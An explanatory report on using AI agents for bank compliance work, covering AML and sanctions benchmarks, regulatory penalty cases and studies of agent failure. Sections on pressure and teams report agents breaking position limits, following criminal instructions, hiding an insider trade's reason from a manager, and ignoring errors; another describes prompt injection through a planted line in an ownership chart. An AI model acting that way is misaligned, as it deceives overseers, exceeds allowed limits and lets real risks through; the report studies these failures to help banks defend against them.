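The people on regulatory watchlists are a more useful test, because an adverse-media search might find something the bank doesn't already know. They scored only 0.17 to 0.18 on average. Some may have committed minor offences that deserve a low score, but the agent may also have failed to find or recognise serious ones. Readers can't tell from the published figures how much each explanation contributed.

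The agent averages its answers to each question across all the pages, which could hide serious news. If one page reports a fraud conviction and scores 0.9, and nine harmless pages score 0, the average risk is only 0.09. The model also receives the individual scores before it gives its final answer, so it can still take the conviction into account. But the system reads only the first ten search results and only English sources, so it would miss the conviction if the report ranked lower or was in another language.

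### Making the model cite its evidence

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a system for reviewing money-laundering alerts. For each alert, software collects the relevant bank policies, customer details, transactions and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier. A language model then decides whether to dismiss the alert, keep monitoring or escalate. It must cite items for its claims and list any evidence that is missing or contradicts its decision. Software checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates in the answer match them, and sends faulty answers back for correction.

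The system then runs counterfactual checks, which test whether changing the facts changes the model's answer. Suppose the model escalates an alert because a customer made several cash deposits just below the reporting threshold. The system can change those deposits and test whether the model still escalates the alert. It can also remove an item that the model marked as important and test whether the model stops relying on it.

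The researchers used synthetic data, mainly 20,000 alerts generated by a statistical model fitted to the confidential records of a bank, Spar Nord. The table converts their results into numbers per 100 suspicious alerts. Some alerts counted as not escalated may have been sent to monitoring instead of being dismissed.

| Method | Suspicious alerts not escalated | Innocent alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
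| Fixed rules | 22 | about 355 |
| Machine learning on account data | 34 | about 91 |
| Machine learning on payment networks | 29 | about 83 |
| Language model alone | 40 | about 134 |
| Language model with evidence | 27 | about 76 |
| With evidence and counterfactual checks | 25 | about 67 |

Giving the model evidence improved its results the most. Without evidence, the model did worse than either machine-learning method, and 38% of its citations referred to items that did not exist. Evidence cut that share to 4%, and the full system cut it to 2%. The full system escalated about 290 fewer innocent alerts than the fixed rules did, and missed 3 more suspicious ones. That may be worthwhile for routine alerts, but the system still failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts.

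In the full system, 12% of the sentences in the model's reasons mentioned names or figures that the cited items did not contain. The removal test was more worrying. When the researchers removed an item that the model had treated as critical, the full system adjusted properly in 76% of cases, compared with 57% without the counterfactual checks. In the other 24%, the model's stated reason probably wasn't what had produced the decision. A reviewer could not detect this by checking that the citations were accurate.

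It is not clear why the counterfactual checks improved the decisions as well as the explanations. The published procedure runs them after the model has decided, and no step sends the decision back for revision. Torres and colleagues suggest that the controls help the model focus on relevant evidence. They describe the language models only as a large general-purpose one and a smaller, cheaper one. No experienced investigators reviewed the explanations.

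### Tracing stolen money

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) sets agents a longer task, based on 24 real cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025. Thieves typically pass stolen money through many accounts and swap it for other currencies to hide where it came from. The agent starts with an average of 14 known transfers and searches the records of the Ethereum blockchain for the others. It can look up an account's history, inspect a transaction, or ask for possible swaps and splits. After at most 50 rounds, it submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the case. The researchers compared these lists with labels from two earlier studies.

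GPT-6 Astra attempted each case once. On average, 80.8% of the transfers it submitted were correct, and it found 59.7% of the relevant transfers. These averages weight every case equally, whether it has 20 relevant transfers or 431,719. Across all cases combined, the agent found only about 12,000 of 691,539 relevant transfers, or 1.7%.

The agent failed in several different ways, as these five cases show.

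| Case | Relevant transfers | Relevant transfers retrieved | Transfers submitted | Submitted and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 1,090 | 712 | 712 |
| ATO | 51 | 51 | 333 | 51 |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 189 | 6 | 1 |
| Bybit | 199,518 | about 4,370 | 2,085 | 1,964 |
| Upbit | 431,719 | about 2,700 | 1,800 | 1,533 |

In the Bybit and Upbit cases, the agent did not follow most of the trail. The limit of 50 rounds explains part of this, but in Upbit the agent stopped after 34. It found less than 3% of the relevant accounts in each case, so it probably missed many of the main routes too. An investigator may be able to work without a list of 400,000 transfers, but only if the main routes and final accounts are clear.

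In the BadgerDAO case, the agent retrieved every relevant transfer but left nearly all of them out of its list. The only correct transfer it listed was the clue it had started with. In the ATO case, it submitted 333 of the 334 transfers in the case file, most of them unrelated to the theft.

The agent sometimes had good reason to leave out a transfer. In another case, Lendf.Me, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers it saw but did not submit had an amount of zero. In Vulcan Forged, it left out some payments because the stolen money had mixed with other funds and it couldn't confirm the connection. A bank would want the agent to record such decisions so that an investigator can tell them apart from oversights.

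The researchers also ran four models three times each on Bybit. None retrieved more than about 2% of the relevant transfers. GPT-6 Astra included 52% of the relevant transfers it retrieved in its final list, while three GPT-5.6 models included less than 5% of theirs. The agent compresses its earlier notes when they grow too long, and may have lost some of the evidence then. Fu and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent record of evidence outside the model's working history. A list of unexplored branches could also help keep the agent from stopping too early.

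### Which results carry over to a bank?

The percentages in these tests are poor estimates of the results a bank would get. Confirmed suspicious cases make up less than 1% of transactions, according to *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025). AMLBench contains only known cases, so it can't measure how often an agent would build a case against an innocent customer.

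Synthetic data let a tester count every crime an agent misses, because the data's makers know where the crimes are. But such data contain only the schemes their makers included, and often don't reproduce the missing fields and odd customer behaviour of real records. The same limits apply to a dataset from the FCA, the Alan Turing Institute and two companies, which TLT's *FCA Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering project report* describes as fully synthetic with realistic laundering patterns built in. In *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*, Gosland, Mueller and colleagues invited firms to try AI tools on it in 2026.

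Blockchain records are real, but they differ from a bank's. Anyone can follow a transfer on Ethereum from one account to the next, whereas a bank usually can't follow money once it reaches another bank. But a bank knows who its customers are and can ask them to explain a payment. An agent at a bank might therefore have a shorter trail of transfers to follow but more documents to read.

The ways the agents failed are more likely to generalize than their error rates. An agent could leave out evidence it has already found whether it is reading blockchain transfers or bank statements, and a longer investigation gives it more chances to do so. Supplying evidence and checking citations also seems likely to help in other settings, although the size of the benefit will vary. The logistic regression's success depends more on the bank's data. A bank may have thousands of past decisions on money-laundering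 alerts to train such a model on, but only a handful of confirmed spoofing cases.

A bank can easily test whether account names affect an agent's decisions by giving it the same old alerts twice, once with the real names and once with neutral ones, and counting how many decisions change. The bank doesn't need to know which alerts were real misconduct, but it should also repeat some alerts unchanged to see how often the agent's decisions change even when the names don't.

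## What has gone wrong when automated checks missed something?

In the best-documented failures, the software usually raised no alert because it compared names badly, used only part of a list or never received the data. In one case, a reviewer identified a sanctioned customer but wrongly concluded that the sanctions had ended. The regulators' notices on the six firms below describe conventional software and human reviewers, not language models. They show which faults an AI agent would inherit from the systems around it, but not how often an agent would miss something.

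| Firm | Check | Duration of the main fault | How the firm found it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Sanctions screening | February 2015 to February 2017 | Improved its screening tool | $466,912 |
| Bank of Scotland | Sanctions screening | 6 to 24 February 2023 | Investigated a related account | £160,000 |
| Starling Bank | Sanctions screening | July 2017 to early 2023 | Reviewed its screening and saw there were no alerts | £28,959,426 (partly for other failings) |
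| Metro Bank | Transaction monitoring | June 2016 to July 2019 | Tested an upgrade to another system | £16,675,200 |
| JPMorgan | Trade surveillance | 2014 to 2021 | Connected to a new exchange | About $448 million |
| Morgan Stanley | Watch-list surveillance | 1999 to 2003 | Not stated | $10 million |

These cases are a biased sample, since a fault that nobody notices never leads to a penalty.

### Names the software failed to match

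On 24 February 2015, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on SIS, a Slovenian software company, as a narcotics trafficker. Apple, which sold the company's apps, screened its app developers against the new names the same day. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), the screening tool did not match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list, where "d.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

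The two names differ only in capitals and dots, but counting those differences puts them six edits apart, and the longer name has only ten characters.

Apple also had other information that could have revealed the match. The address in its records was the same as the one on the list. The company's majority owner was newly sanctioned too, and Apple had his full name, but it had recorded him as an "account administrator" and screened only the people it had recorded as developers.

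An improved tool identified SIS in February 2017, and Apple immediately stopped paying into SIS's account. But for months it kept paying another company, which had been set up a few days after the sanctions began and had taken over some of SIS's apps. Apple made 47 payments in all. It paid less than 1% of the maximum penalty of $74.3 million, partly because it had reported the case itself.

OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), from the UK Treasury's sanctions office, describes a sanctioned British citizen who opened an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland, on 6 February 2023. The bank's screening software raised no alert. The customer's UK passport spelled the name differently from the sanctions list, with two characters changed in the forename and one in the surname, and it gave no middle name. The changed characters were common alternatives for writing Russian names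 in English.

The bank's parent company, Lloyds, already had the passport spelling on a commercial list of politically exposed persons. Lloyds used that list for a separate check, which raised an alert the day after the account opened, but had not added such spellings to its sanctions screening. OFSI doesn't require firms to buy commercial lists, but it treated the failure to use information the bank already held as an aggravating factor.

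### The right customer and the wrong conclusion

On 20 February, a reviewer examined the alert about the customer's political exposure. A news search showed that the customer was a sanctioned person. But the EU had removed the customer from its list, and the reviewer wrongly concluded that the UK had too. The account stayed open for four more days, until staff investigating a related account realised who the customer was.

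The account received £76,000, of which £75,000 arrived after the review had begun. The bank's procedures for these reviews did not explicitly tell staff to send every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team. With that instruction, the reviewer would not have needed to work out which list still applied. OFSI set the penalty at £320,000, then halved it because the bank had promptly reported itself.

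The FCA described other human errors in its May 2026 review of sanctions controls. Analysts at a wholesale bank, under pressure to meet internal targets, skipped a mandatory escalation and missed the links between salary payments and ships associated with sanctioned people. Staff at a retail bank identified a customer whose assets they had to freeze, but did not know how to restrict the account. They put a marker on it but left the debit card working, and the customer's next card payment went through.

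### A list reduced to 39 people

Starling, a British app-based bank, had automatically screened its customers against the UK sanctions list since 2017. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling explains that a wrong setting limited the screening to listed people with UK citizenship or residence, who made up 39 of the 3,088 people and entities on the list, or about 1.3%. At least one sanctioned person opened an account.

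In January 2023, Starling's compliance staff began a full review of the screening process and noticed that the system had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. Starling corrected the setting and screened its 3.5 million active customers again, which produced about 48,000 alerts, one for every 73 customers.

A bank of Starling's size should have been suspicious much sooner about getting no alerts at all. But Starling did not regularly track how many sanctions alerts it got, and it had no record of ever testing the system's settings.

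Starling had also received a warning in March 2021, when the FCA wrote that the bank was screening customers only against listed people known to live in the UK or have links to it, contrary to its own policy. The FCA added that Starling had accepted the risk of missing someone who had moved to the UK unnoticed, but had given little explanation for doing so. The notice describes the fault as a misconfiguration, yet some people at the bank seem to have known about the limit almost two years before Starling removed it.

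Starling was fined nearly £29 million for the screening fault and for opening 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing to stop taking them on.

### Transactions that never reached the system

Metro Bank started using an automated transaction monitoring system in June 2016. To monitor a transaction, the system needed a customer record, an account record and a transaction record. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro, an error in the code that selected the data left out the account record if a customer opened an account and used it on the same day. The system then rejected the account's transactions without monitoring them, including later ones, until the bank next updated the account record.

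The error affected about 166,000 accounts, and more than 46.5 million transactions worth over £31.5 billion went unmonitored. The affected customers may have been riskier than average, because someone who opens an account to launder money has a reason to use it immediately.

Metro found the error in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to its main banking records, and fixed it that July. Because of this error and other faults, the bank had failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions by December 2020, about 6% of the total. A later review of many of them led to 153 additional suspicious activity reports.

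The monitoring system put rejected records in folders that staff called "Bad Data", and nobody regularly reviewed the transactions in them. Relatively junior staff tried to raise the problem in 2017 and 2018, and in January 2018 a steering group on financial crime agreed to look into it. The final minutes of that meeting left out the decision because the problem appeared unsubstantiated. The group did not discuss the problem again until April 2019.

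In December 2020, Metro introduced a daily count that compares the records sent with those the monitoring system received or rejected. Suppose the bank sends a million transactions, and the system accepts 940,000 and rejects 60,000. The totals agree because no record was lost on the way. But 6% of the transactions are still unmonitored, so someone also has to work through the rejected ones.

JPMorgan regularly checked whether its surveillance data were complete, but the check did not cover data that came directly from exchanges. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024), the bank assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. The fault was in the bank's own systems, where staff had not configured some feeds to deliver complete data to the surveillance software.

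From 2014 to 2021, JPMorgan failed to monitor more than 99% of order messages on one US exchange. The bank said most of these messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange. It discovered the gaps in June 2021 while adding a new exchange. Nine months earlier, while settling a spoofing case, it had told the CFTC that its systems monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. The bank says it did not know about the gaps at the time.

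Three US regulators fined the bank a total of about $448 million. The OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, found gaps on at least 30 trading venues and fined it $250 million. The Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined it about $98.2 million. The CFTC (2024) imposed a $200 million penalty but offset $100 million of it against the other two.

### Trades that nobody compared with the watch list

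The SEC (2006) found that, from at least 1999 to 2003, Morgan Stanley did no daily surveillance of some or all of the securities of about 3,000 companies on its watch list.

The firm's watch-list surveillance had other gaps, which lasted for different periods. It did not cover hundreds of thousands of accounts held by employees and people connected to them, or about 30,000 other accounts that the firm had not recognised as belonging to employees. It also left out some options and other derivatives on watch-list companies.

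Any of these gaps could have hidden the settlements employee's purchase of Birch shares, even with Birch correctly on the watch list. The system would have raised no alert if it left out Birch's shares, or if the bank had not recorded the account as an employee's. He could also have avoided an alert by buying options instead.

A more recent case concerns trades employees made through other brokers. FINRA fined Barclays Capital $325,000 in December 2025, according to Nutter's *Securities Enforcement Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. Barclays received no electronic data for about 7% of its employees' outside accounts. Over one year, it failed to collect, or to review on time, about 8,200 account statements. Employees also made 161 trades without prior approval.

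If an employee doesn't ask for approval, the firm may learn of the trade only from the account statement, which is too late to stop it.

### The UK's tests of screening systems

The FCA's 2026 review covered sanctions controls at more than 150 firms. For the review, the regulator tested firms' screening systems with names from the UK sanctions list, but it does not say how many firms it tested.

As the FCA words them, the results mentioned earlier, 90% for exact names and 75% for variants, are shares of the alerts raised, not of the names tested, so they are not detection rates. If a tester enters 100 altered names and the system raises 60 alerts, 45 of them correct, the result on this measure is 75%, even though the system found only 45 of the 100 names. The reported results improved during the testing.

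Many of the faults resembled those in the penalty cases. Some lists from outside suppliers contained errors or left names out, and some firms or their suppliers had excluded whole categories of names and had not recently reviewed that decision. One wholesale bank's filter recognised ship names only with certain prefixes or in certain formats. At another, a failed data feed between two internal systems left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period. In several cases, firms had to ask their supplier why a test name had raised no alert.

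The FCA also found customer records in which the birth date was missing, incomplete or a placeholder. This is a problem for the date check that Huyut proposed as a first step in clearing alerts. If a bank enters 1 January 1900 whenever it doesn't know a customer's birth date, that date will conflict with almost every list entry, and the software will clear those customers' alerts, including any that are true matches.

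Most firms can't learn much from true matches because they rarely see one. Among firms that reported screening their customers, 95% had found no true match among their clients since 2022, and 98% had found none among the payments they screened. Finding none is therefore not evidence of a fault. For a large bank, getting no alerts at all, as happened at Starling, is a much better warning sign.

### Which of these faults would a language model have prevented?

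An agent that only reviewed alerts could have prevented at most one of the main failures, the reviewer's mistake at Bank of Scotland. In the others, the agent would have had no alert to review. The table sorts the faults by type and also covers a wider role for the model.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Could a language model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor matching | Apple, Bank of Scotland | Yes, if it had compared the two names |
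| Incomplete list | Bank of Scotland | Only by recognising the missing spelling |
| Wrong settings | Starling | No, it would have inherited the fault |
| Missing data | Metro, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Barclays | No, it would have inherited the fault |
| Wrong human decision | Bank of Scotland | Possibly, with access to the current list |

A language model would probably have recognised "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." as the same company, as would ordinary software that ignores capitals and punctuation. Apple fixed the problem by reconfiguring its existing tool. The Bank of Scotland case is a better argument for using a model, because the two spellings of the name differed in several small ways and would not have matched even if capitals and punctuation were ignored.

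The model would still have to receive the right pair of names. In the tiered design that Allen and Hatfield proposed, it receives a pair only if ordinary software scores the names' similarity at 45 or more out of 100. A plain edit count that treats capitals and dots as differences would score the two SIS names at 40, so the model would never receive them. Allen and Hatfield standardised names before scoring them, which might have prevented this, but a bank that skipped that step could miss an easy match.

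At Bank of Scotland, an agent could have settled the question the reviewer got wrong by searching the current UK list for the name given in the news reports. However, an agent without access to the list could have read about the EU's decision and made the same mistake. An agent following the bank's written procedure would also have had no explicit instruction to escalate the case. A fixed rule that sends every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team would have worked for both a person and an agent.

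An agent could make missing data harder to notice. If Metro had asked one to investigate a customer whose payments never reached the monitoring system, the agent would have found no earlier alerts and might have reported this as evidence of a clean history. An agent that could also search the payment system might have noticed that an account with 300 payments had none in the monitoring system. But a daily count of records, followed by a review of the rejected ones, would find such gaps without a language model.

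Planting test cases would also have exposed some of these faults. Starling could have added a fictitious customer with the name of a listed person who had no connection to the UK. The missing alert would have revealed the wrong setting the first time the screening ran. But a test case has to reproduce the conditions that trigger the fault. At Metro, a test account would have exposed the fault only if it was used on the day it was opened.

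A bank that tests an agent by giving it alerts directly learns only how the agent handles the alerts it receives. If the bank instead enters a test customer at account opening, it also tests the data feeds, the list, the settings and the name search.

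## How does an agent come to clear what it should flag, and do human reviewers catch it?

An agent can wrongly clear an alert because it searched badly, trusted the wrong text, gave way to pressure or decided against its own analysis. Human reviewers catch some of these mistakes, but they usually don't see the alerts an agent clears. Most of the measurements come from outside banking, so they are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they do.

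### Decisions that contradict the reasons

In Huyut's sanctions test, the models' decisions followed from their own assessments in at least 98.6% of alerts. But in most of Qwen's misses, the decision did not follow from the assessment.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied the same problem in poker, where software can calculate a reference move for every hand. The agents wrote down their chance of winning, the price of staying in, a rule for comparing the two, and a decision. They almost always played the move they had announced. But in about a third of the errors by Claude Haiku 4.5 that Wang could classify, the estimates were reasonable and the rule was right, yet the decision didn't follow from them. In nearly all of these cases Haiku was too cautious, whereas Qwen's contradictions let listed people through. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such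 mistakes from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

Wang also found that a simple program that read the decision from the agent's prose reported contradictions in 22% to 26% of cases, mostly because the prose mentioned moves the agent had considered and rejected. When the agent stated its decision in a labelled line, the program reported contradictions in less than 2% of cases. An automatic check for contradictions therefore works best if the agent puts each assessment and the decision in separate fields.

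That comparison can't show whether the stated reasons produced the decision. When Torres and colleagues removed evidence that a model had treated as critical, a model working without their retrieval system adjusted properly in only 39% of cases.

### Searches that find nothing

Security teams review alerts about possible intrusions much as banks review compliance alerts, with a first check that either closes or escalates each one. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, of which 225 belonged to an attack. They tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The agents could search the network's records before deciding. The best design wrongly cleared 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst wrongly cleared 70.2%.

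Many of these mistakes followed an empty search. One design cleared 30.3% of attack alerts when it had found at least one record, but 98.6% when it had found none. Across all five designs, the agents cleared 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 211 of those (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an empty search was practically no evidence that an alert was safe to clear.

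An agent reviewing the settlements employee who bought Birch shares might search for messages to the deal team under an old employee number, find none, and write "no contact with the deal team". A bank can require a positive reason for clearing an alert and treat an empty search as an open question. Four of the five designs did roughly the opposite, finding fewer records before clearing an alert than before escalating one.

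### Text that acts as an instruction

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it examines as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Someone can exploit this by putting an instruction in a document, which is known as prompt injection. Suppose Alder's ownership chart includes a line telling automated reviewers that the bank has already verified the owners and the file needs no more checks. An agent might obey that line, even though a person would find it suspicious.

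Public sources carry the same risk. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* predicts that someone will eventually plant such text in a biography on a government website. No published test appears to measure how often this works against a compliance agent.

A bank can limit the damage by having one model read the document and return only fixed fields, such as each owner's name and percentage, while a separate step that never sees the document makes the decision. This blocks most instructions in the document, but it doesn't catch false or incomplete information. If an ownership chart leaves out a sanctioned shareholder, the fields will too, so the bank still has to compare them with an independent source such as a company register.

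### A confident colleague

A relationship manager messages the agent: "I've known this client for 15 years. He isn't the man on the list, and we need this closed today." The message contains no birth date, document or other evidence that would justify clearing the alert.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how 12 models respond to this kind of pressure. Each model acted as a purchasing assistant in a simulated workplace chat. An environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000, and the certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. Demands from managers and pressure from employees, such as deadlines or claims of authority, caused large compliance failures across the models. Employees could also persuade an agent that was breaking the rule to follow it. Under identical conditions, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%,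 and neither standard benchmarks nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance rate.

The wording of the rule also mattered. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt said only that the regulation required certified suppliers, but complied 34% of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. An agent's instructions should probably state what the policy forbids and leave out the odds of getting caught.

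In 96% of the violations, the agent mentioned the rule it was breaking. A bank could therefore search for mentions of exceptions or a colleague's assurances in the agent's reasons for clearing alerts, although it would miss the violations in which the agent didn't mention the rule.

### A target that the rules don't allow

In the best-known experiment on pressure, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn ran GPT-4 as a trading agent in a simulated company and gave it an insider tip. Under pressure from its manager to perform, it made the illegal trade and then hid the reason when it reported back, as Okamoto and colleagues recount. Strong prohibitions in its instructions made the deception less common but did not eliminate it.

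*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the experiment does not show that the model formed an intention to deceive on its own, because the prompt supplied the agent's role and goal. This is a fair objection to claims about the model's motives. But a bank also gives its agent a role and a goal, and a hidden insider trade is still illegal if the model was playing a role.

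Newer models still break rules under pressure. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, had eight models, including GPT-5.4, manage a simulated portfolio for 30 rounds with a limit on position size. The return target rose every ten rounds. No model broke the limit in the first ten. In the next ten, the target was higher than any permitted trade could achieve, and on average 87.5% of the models' trades broke the limit. The same models never broke it when the target stayed at its first level. (The percentages leave out rounds in which a model took no action.)

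In separate tests of single decisions, all eight models refused when a user explicitly asked them to exceed the position limit. Two of them exceeded it more than 90% of the time when given only a return target. A bank that tests its agent by telling it to break the rules could therefore miss violations the agent would commit unprompted.

Models respond very differently. When the task was to cut wage costs, three of the eight never paid less than the legal minimum, however low the target. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models that had been told to protect a company's profits, and 12 followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs. The four that resisted included GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which covers finance among other fields, found that agents that completed their tasks under pressure often followed far fewer of the rules.

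In compliance, a manager might tell the agent to reduce a queue of 5,000 alerts to 1,000 by Friday when the policy allows it to clear only 3,000. The agent can meet that target only by clearing 1,000 alerts that it should escalate, even though nobody has told it to break the policy. The simplest protection is to keep such targets out of the agent's instructions. Within a single ten-round phase, most of the portfolio agents went from full compliance to breaking the limit in at least 90% of trades, so a bank that watches for a gradual rise in clearances may notice too late.

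### A new version of the model

A supplier may replace the model behind an agent while the bank's instructions stay the same. If the new version acts at a lower level of confidence, it will clear alerts that the old one would have escalated.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows how much models can differ in when they escalate. Eight models made predictions about such things as loan approvals and cancelled hotel bookings. They were also given the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases, then chose whether to act on their prediction or escalate. For each model, the researchers estimated the stated accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, so at a stated accuracy of 75%, GPT-5-mini would usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. The two Qwen3.5 models differed by 25 percentage points. Each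 pair consists of different models from the same family, so an update to a single model might cause a smaller shift.

The researchers also derive that an agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of an escalation to the cost of a wrong action. If a wrong clearance costs 1,000 times as much as an investigation, the agent should clear an alert only when it is at least 99.9% sure. Stating the costs in the prompt barely helped the smaller Qwen model, whose share of correct choices rose from 62.0% to 63.9%. With extended reasoning as well, the share reached 78.8%.

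Before a bank accepts an update, it can run the old and new versions on the same past alerts and compare their decisions one by one. Comparing only the totals could miss changes, because both versions could clear 9,400 of 10,000 alerts but disagree about which ones.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose one of a bank's 40 level-1 reviewers wrongly thinks that Abdurrahman and Abd al-Rahman are different names. If the reviewers share the work equally, that mistake affects one in 40 of the relevant alerts. A model that handles all of the alerts and makes the same mistake could affect nearly every one. KYC and payment checks that use the same model could repeat the mistake, so a second check may not catch what the first one missed.

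The security test gives a rough idea of how much misses can overlap. If the five designs had missed attacks independently, about 9 of the 225 attack alerts would have got past all of them, but 26 did. The designs shared a model and a search tool, but the shared model may not explain the whole difference, because some alerts may have been hard for anyone. At least one design caught each of the other 199, which suggests that changing how an agent investigates can help even if the model stays the same.

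### Why agents in a team check less

Splitting the work among several agents creates another problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same Claude model. In one task, a project manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible.

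The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' software did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, and 5 points or less with two of the older models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a good result on one task is a poor predictor of the result on another.

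The transcripts of the sepsis task suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they saw fewer of its mistakes. When they did see one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the news recommender.

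A chain of compliance agents divides labor in a similar way. In Deutsche Bank's supplier review, for example, the agent that reads the documents might notice a serious problem that none of the control questions cover and treat it as outside its job. The study's ten consulting tasks, in which agents wrote proposals for clients, are closer in subject to compliance, since one client wanted help getting around sanctions. On those tasks, the gap was clear for one older model but smaller for most others.

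The teams in the study were making a single product with goals designed to conflict. A compliance chain handles one case after another and can escalate those it can't settle, and a person may review the result. Agents in a compliance chain could well leave problems to others too, though the gap would probably be a different size.

Some obvious remedies, such as giving the agents a group chat or having them review each other's work, were unreliable. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written safety specification. A bank could similarly let one agent see the entire file and reopen any step, and could write down what the chain must never clear.

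### Do people notice the agent's mistakes?

The usual safeguard is a person who approves each decision. Its main weakness is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if correcting it took extra effort. A bank creates the same problem if its reviewers can accept a clearance with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it.

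There is little direct evidence from money-laundering alerts. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes investigators who saw a model's rating of each alert as low, medium or high risk. One investigator, who had never looked at the numbers behind the rating, said it "influences me quite a bit". The study did not measure whether this influence led to more mistakes.

Experiments in other fields have measured how often wrong AI advice misleads people. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it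 made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) looked only at wrong advice on easy identification tasks. Cadets at the US military academy followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, and members of the public 18.2%.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used specialists doing tasks like their own work, while many of the others used online workers with little reason to be careful. Trained compliance staff may therefore do better than the online workers did.

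However, mistakes were far more frequent in these experiments than they would be with a good agent. In the earlier batch of 10,000 alerts, 2 of the cautious agent's 9,407 clearances were wrong. Someone approving those clearances would see thousands of correct ones for each mistake, and their attention would probably fade.

### Alerts that reviewers never see

If an agent clears alerts itself, reviewers usually see only the ones it escalates, so they can't find the cautious agent's 2 misses. They can correct its false positives, but they may also wrongly clear some of the 98 real alerts it escalated.

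Their results can also make a worse agent look better. About 17% of the cautious agent's escalations are real, compared with 21% of the bolder agent's, but the bolder agent misses ten times as many real alerts. A manager who judged the agents by these percentages would choose the bolder one.

The EU will require human intervention in some automated decisions. Huyut argues that if clearing an alert counts as one, a model that sends fewer alerts to people also reduces human involvement in the decisions where misses are most likely.

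### How many cleared alerts should someone re-read?

A bank can find misses directly by re-reading a random sample of cleared alerts. If 1 in every 1,000 cleared alerts should have been flagged, the chance that a sample of *n* alerts contains none of these is 0.999 to the power *n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that figure must fall to 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,995 alerts when rounded up.

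| Real alerts among those cleared | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Reading 2,995 alerts would take about 600 hours at 12 minutes each, the average He and colleagues gave for human experts. That sample is also large enough only if readers recognise every miss. If they recognised only 80% of misses, it would have to grow to 3,744. Readers should not see the agent's decision or reasons, since those could bias them too.

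A rate of 1 in 1,000 is a share of the cleared alerts, and the share of real alerts missed can be much higher. In the batch of 10,000 alerts with 100 real ones, that rate would mean the agent had missed about 9 of the 100.

Finding one miss shows there is a problem but gives little idea of how often misses happen. To estimate the miss rate to within about half its value, the bank would need to find around 15 misses, which means re-reading about 15,000 alerts.

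A bank can save work by sampling more heavily where it expects misses, for example among alerts that the agent cleared after an empty search. If a tenth of the cleared alerts contained 80% of the misses, the miss rate in that group would be 8 in 1,000, and a sample of 373 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The bank should still sample the rest, because it could be wrong about where the misses are.

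### Planted test cases

Planted cases avoid most of the re-reading because the bank already knows the answers. They also measure the share of real alerts that the agent misses, which is the more useful rate. If the agent escalates all of 2,995 independent planted matches, the bank can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases of that kind.

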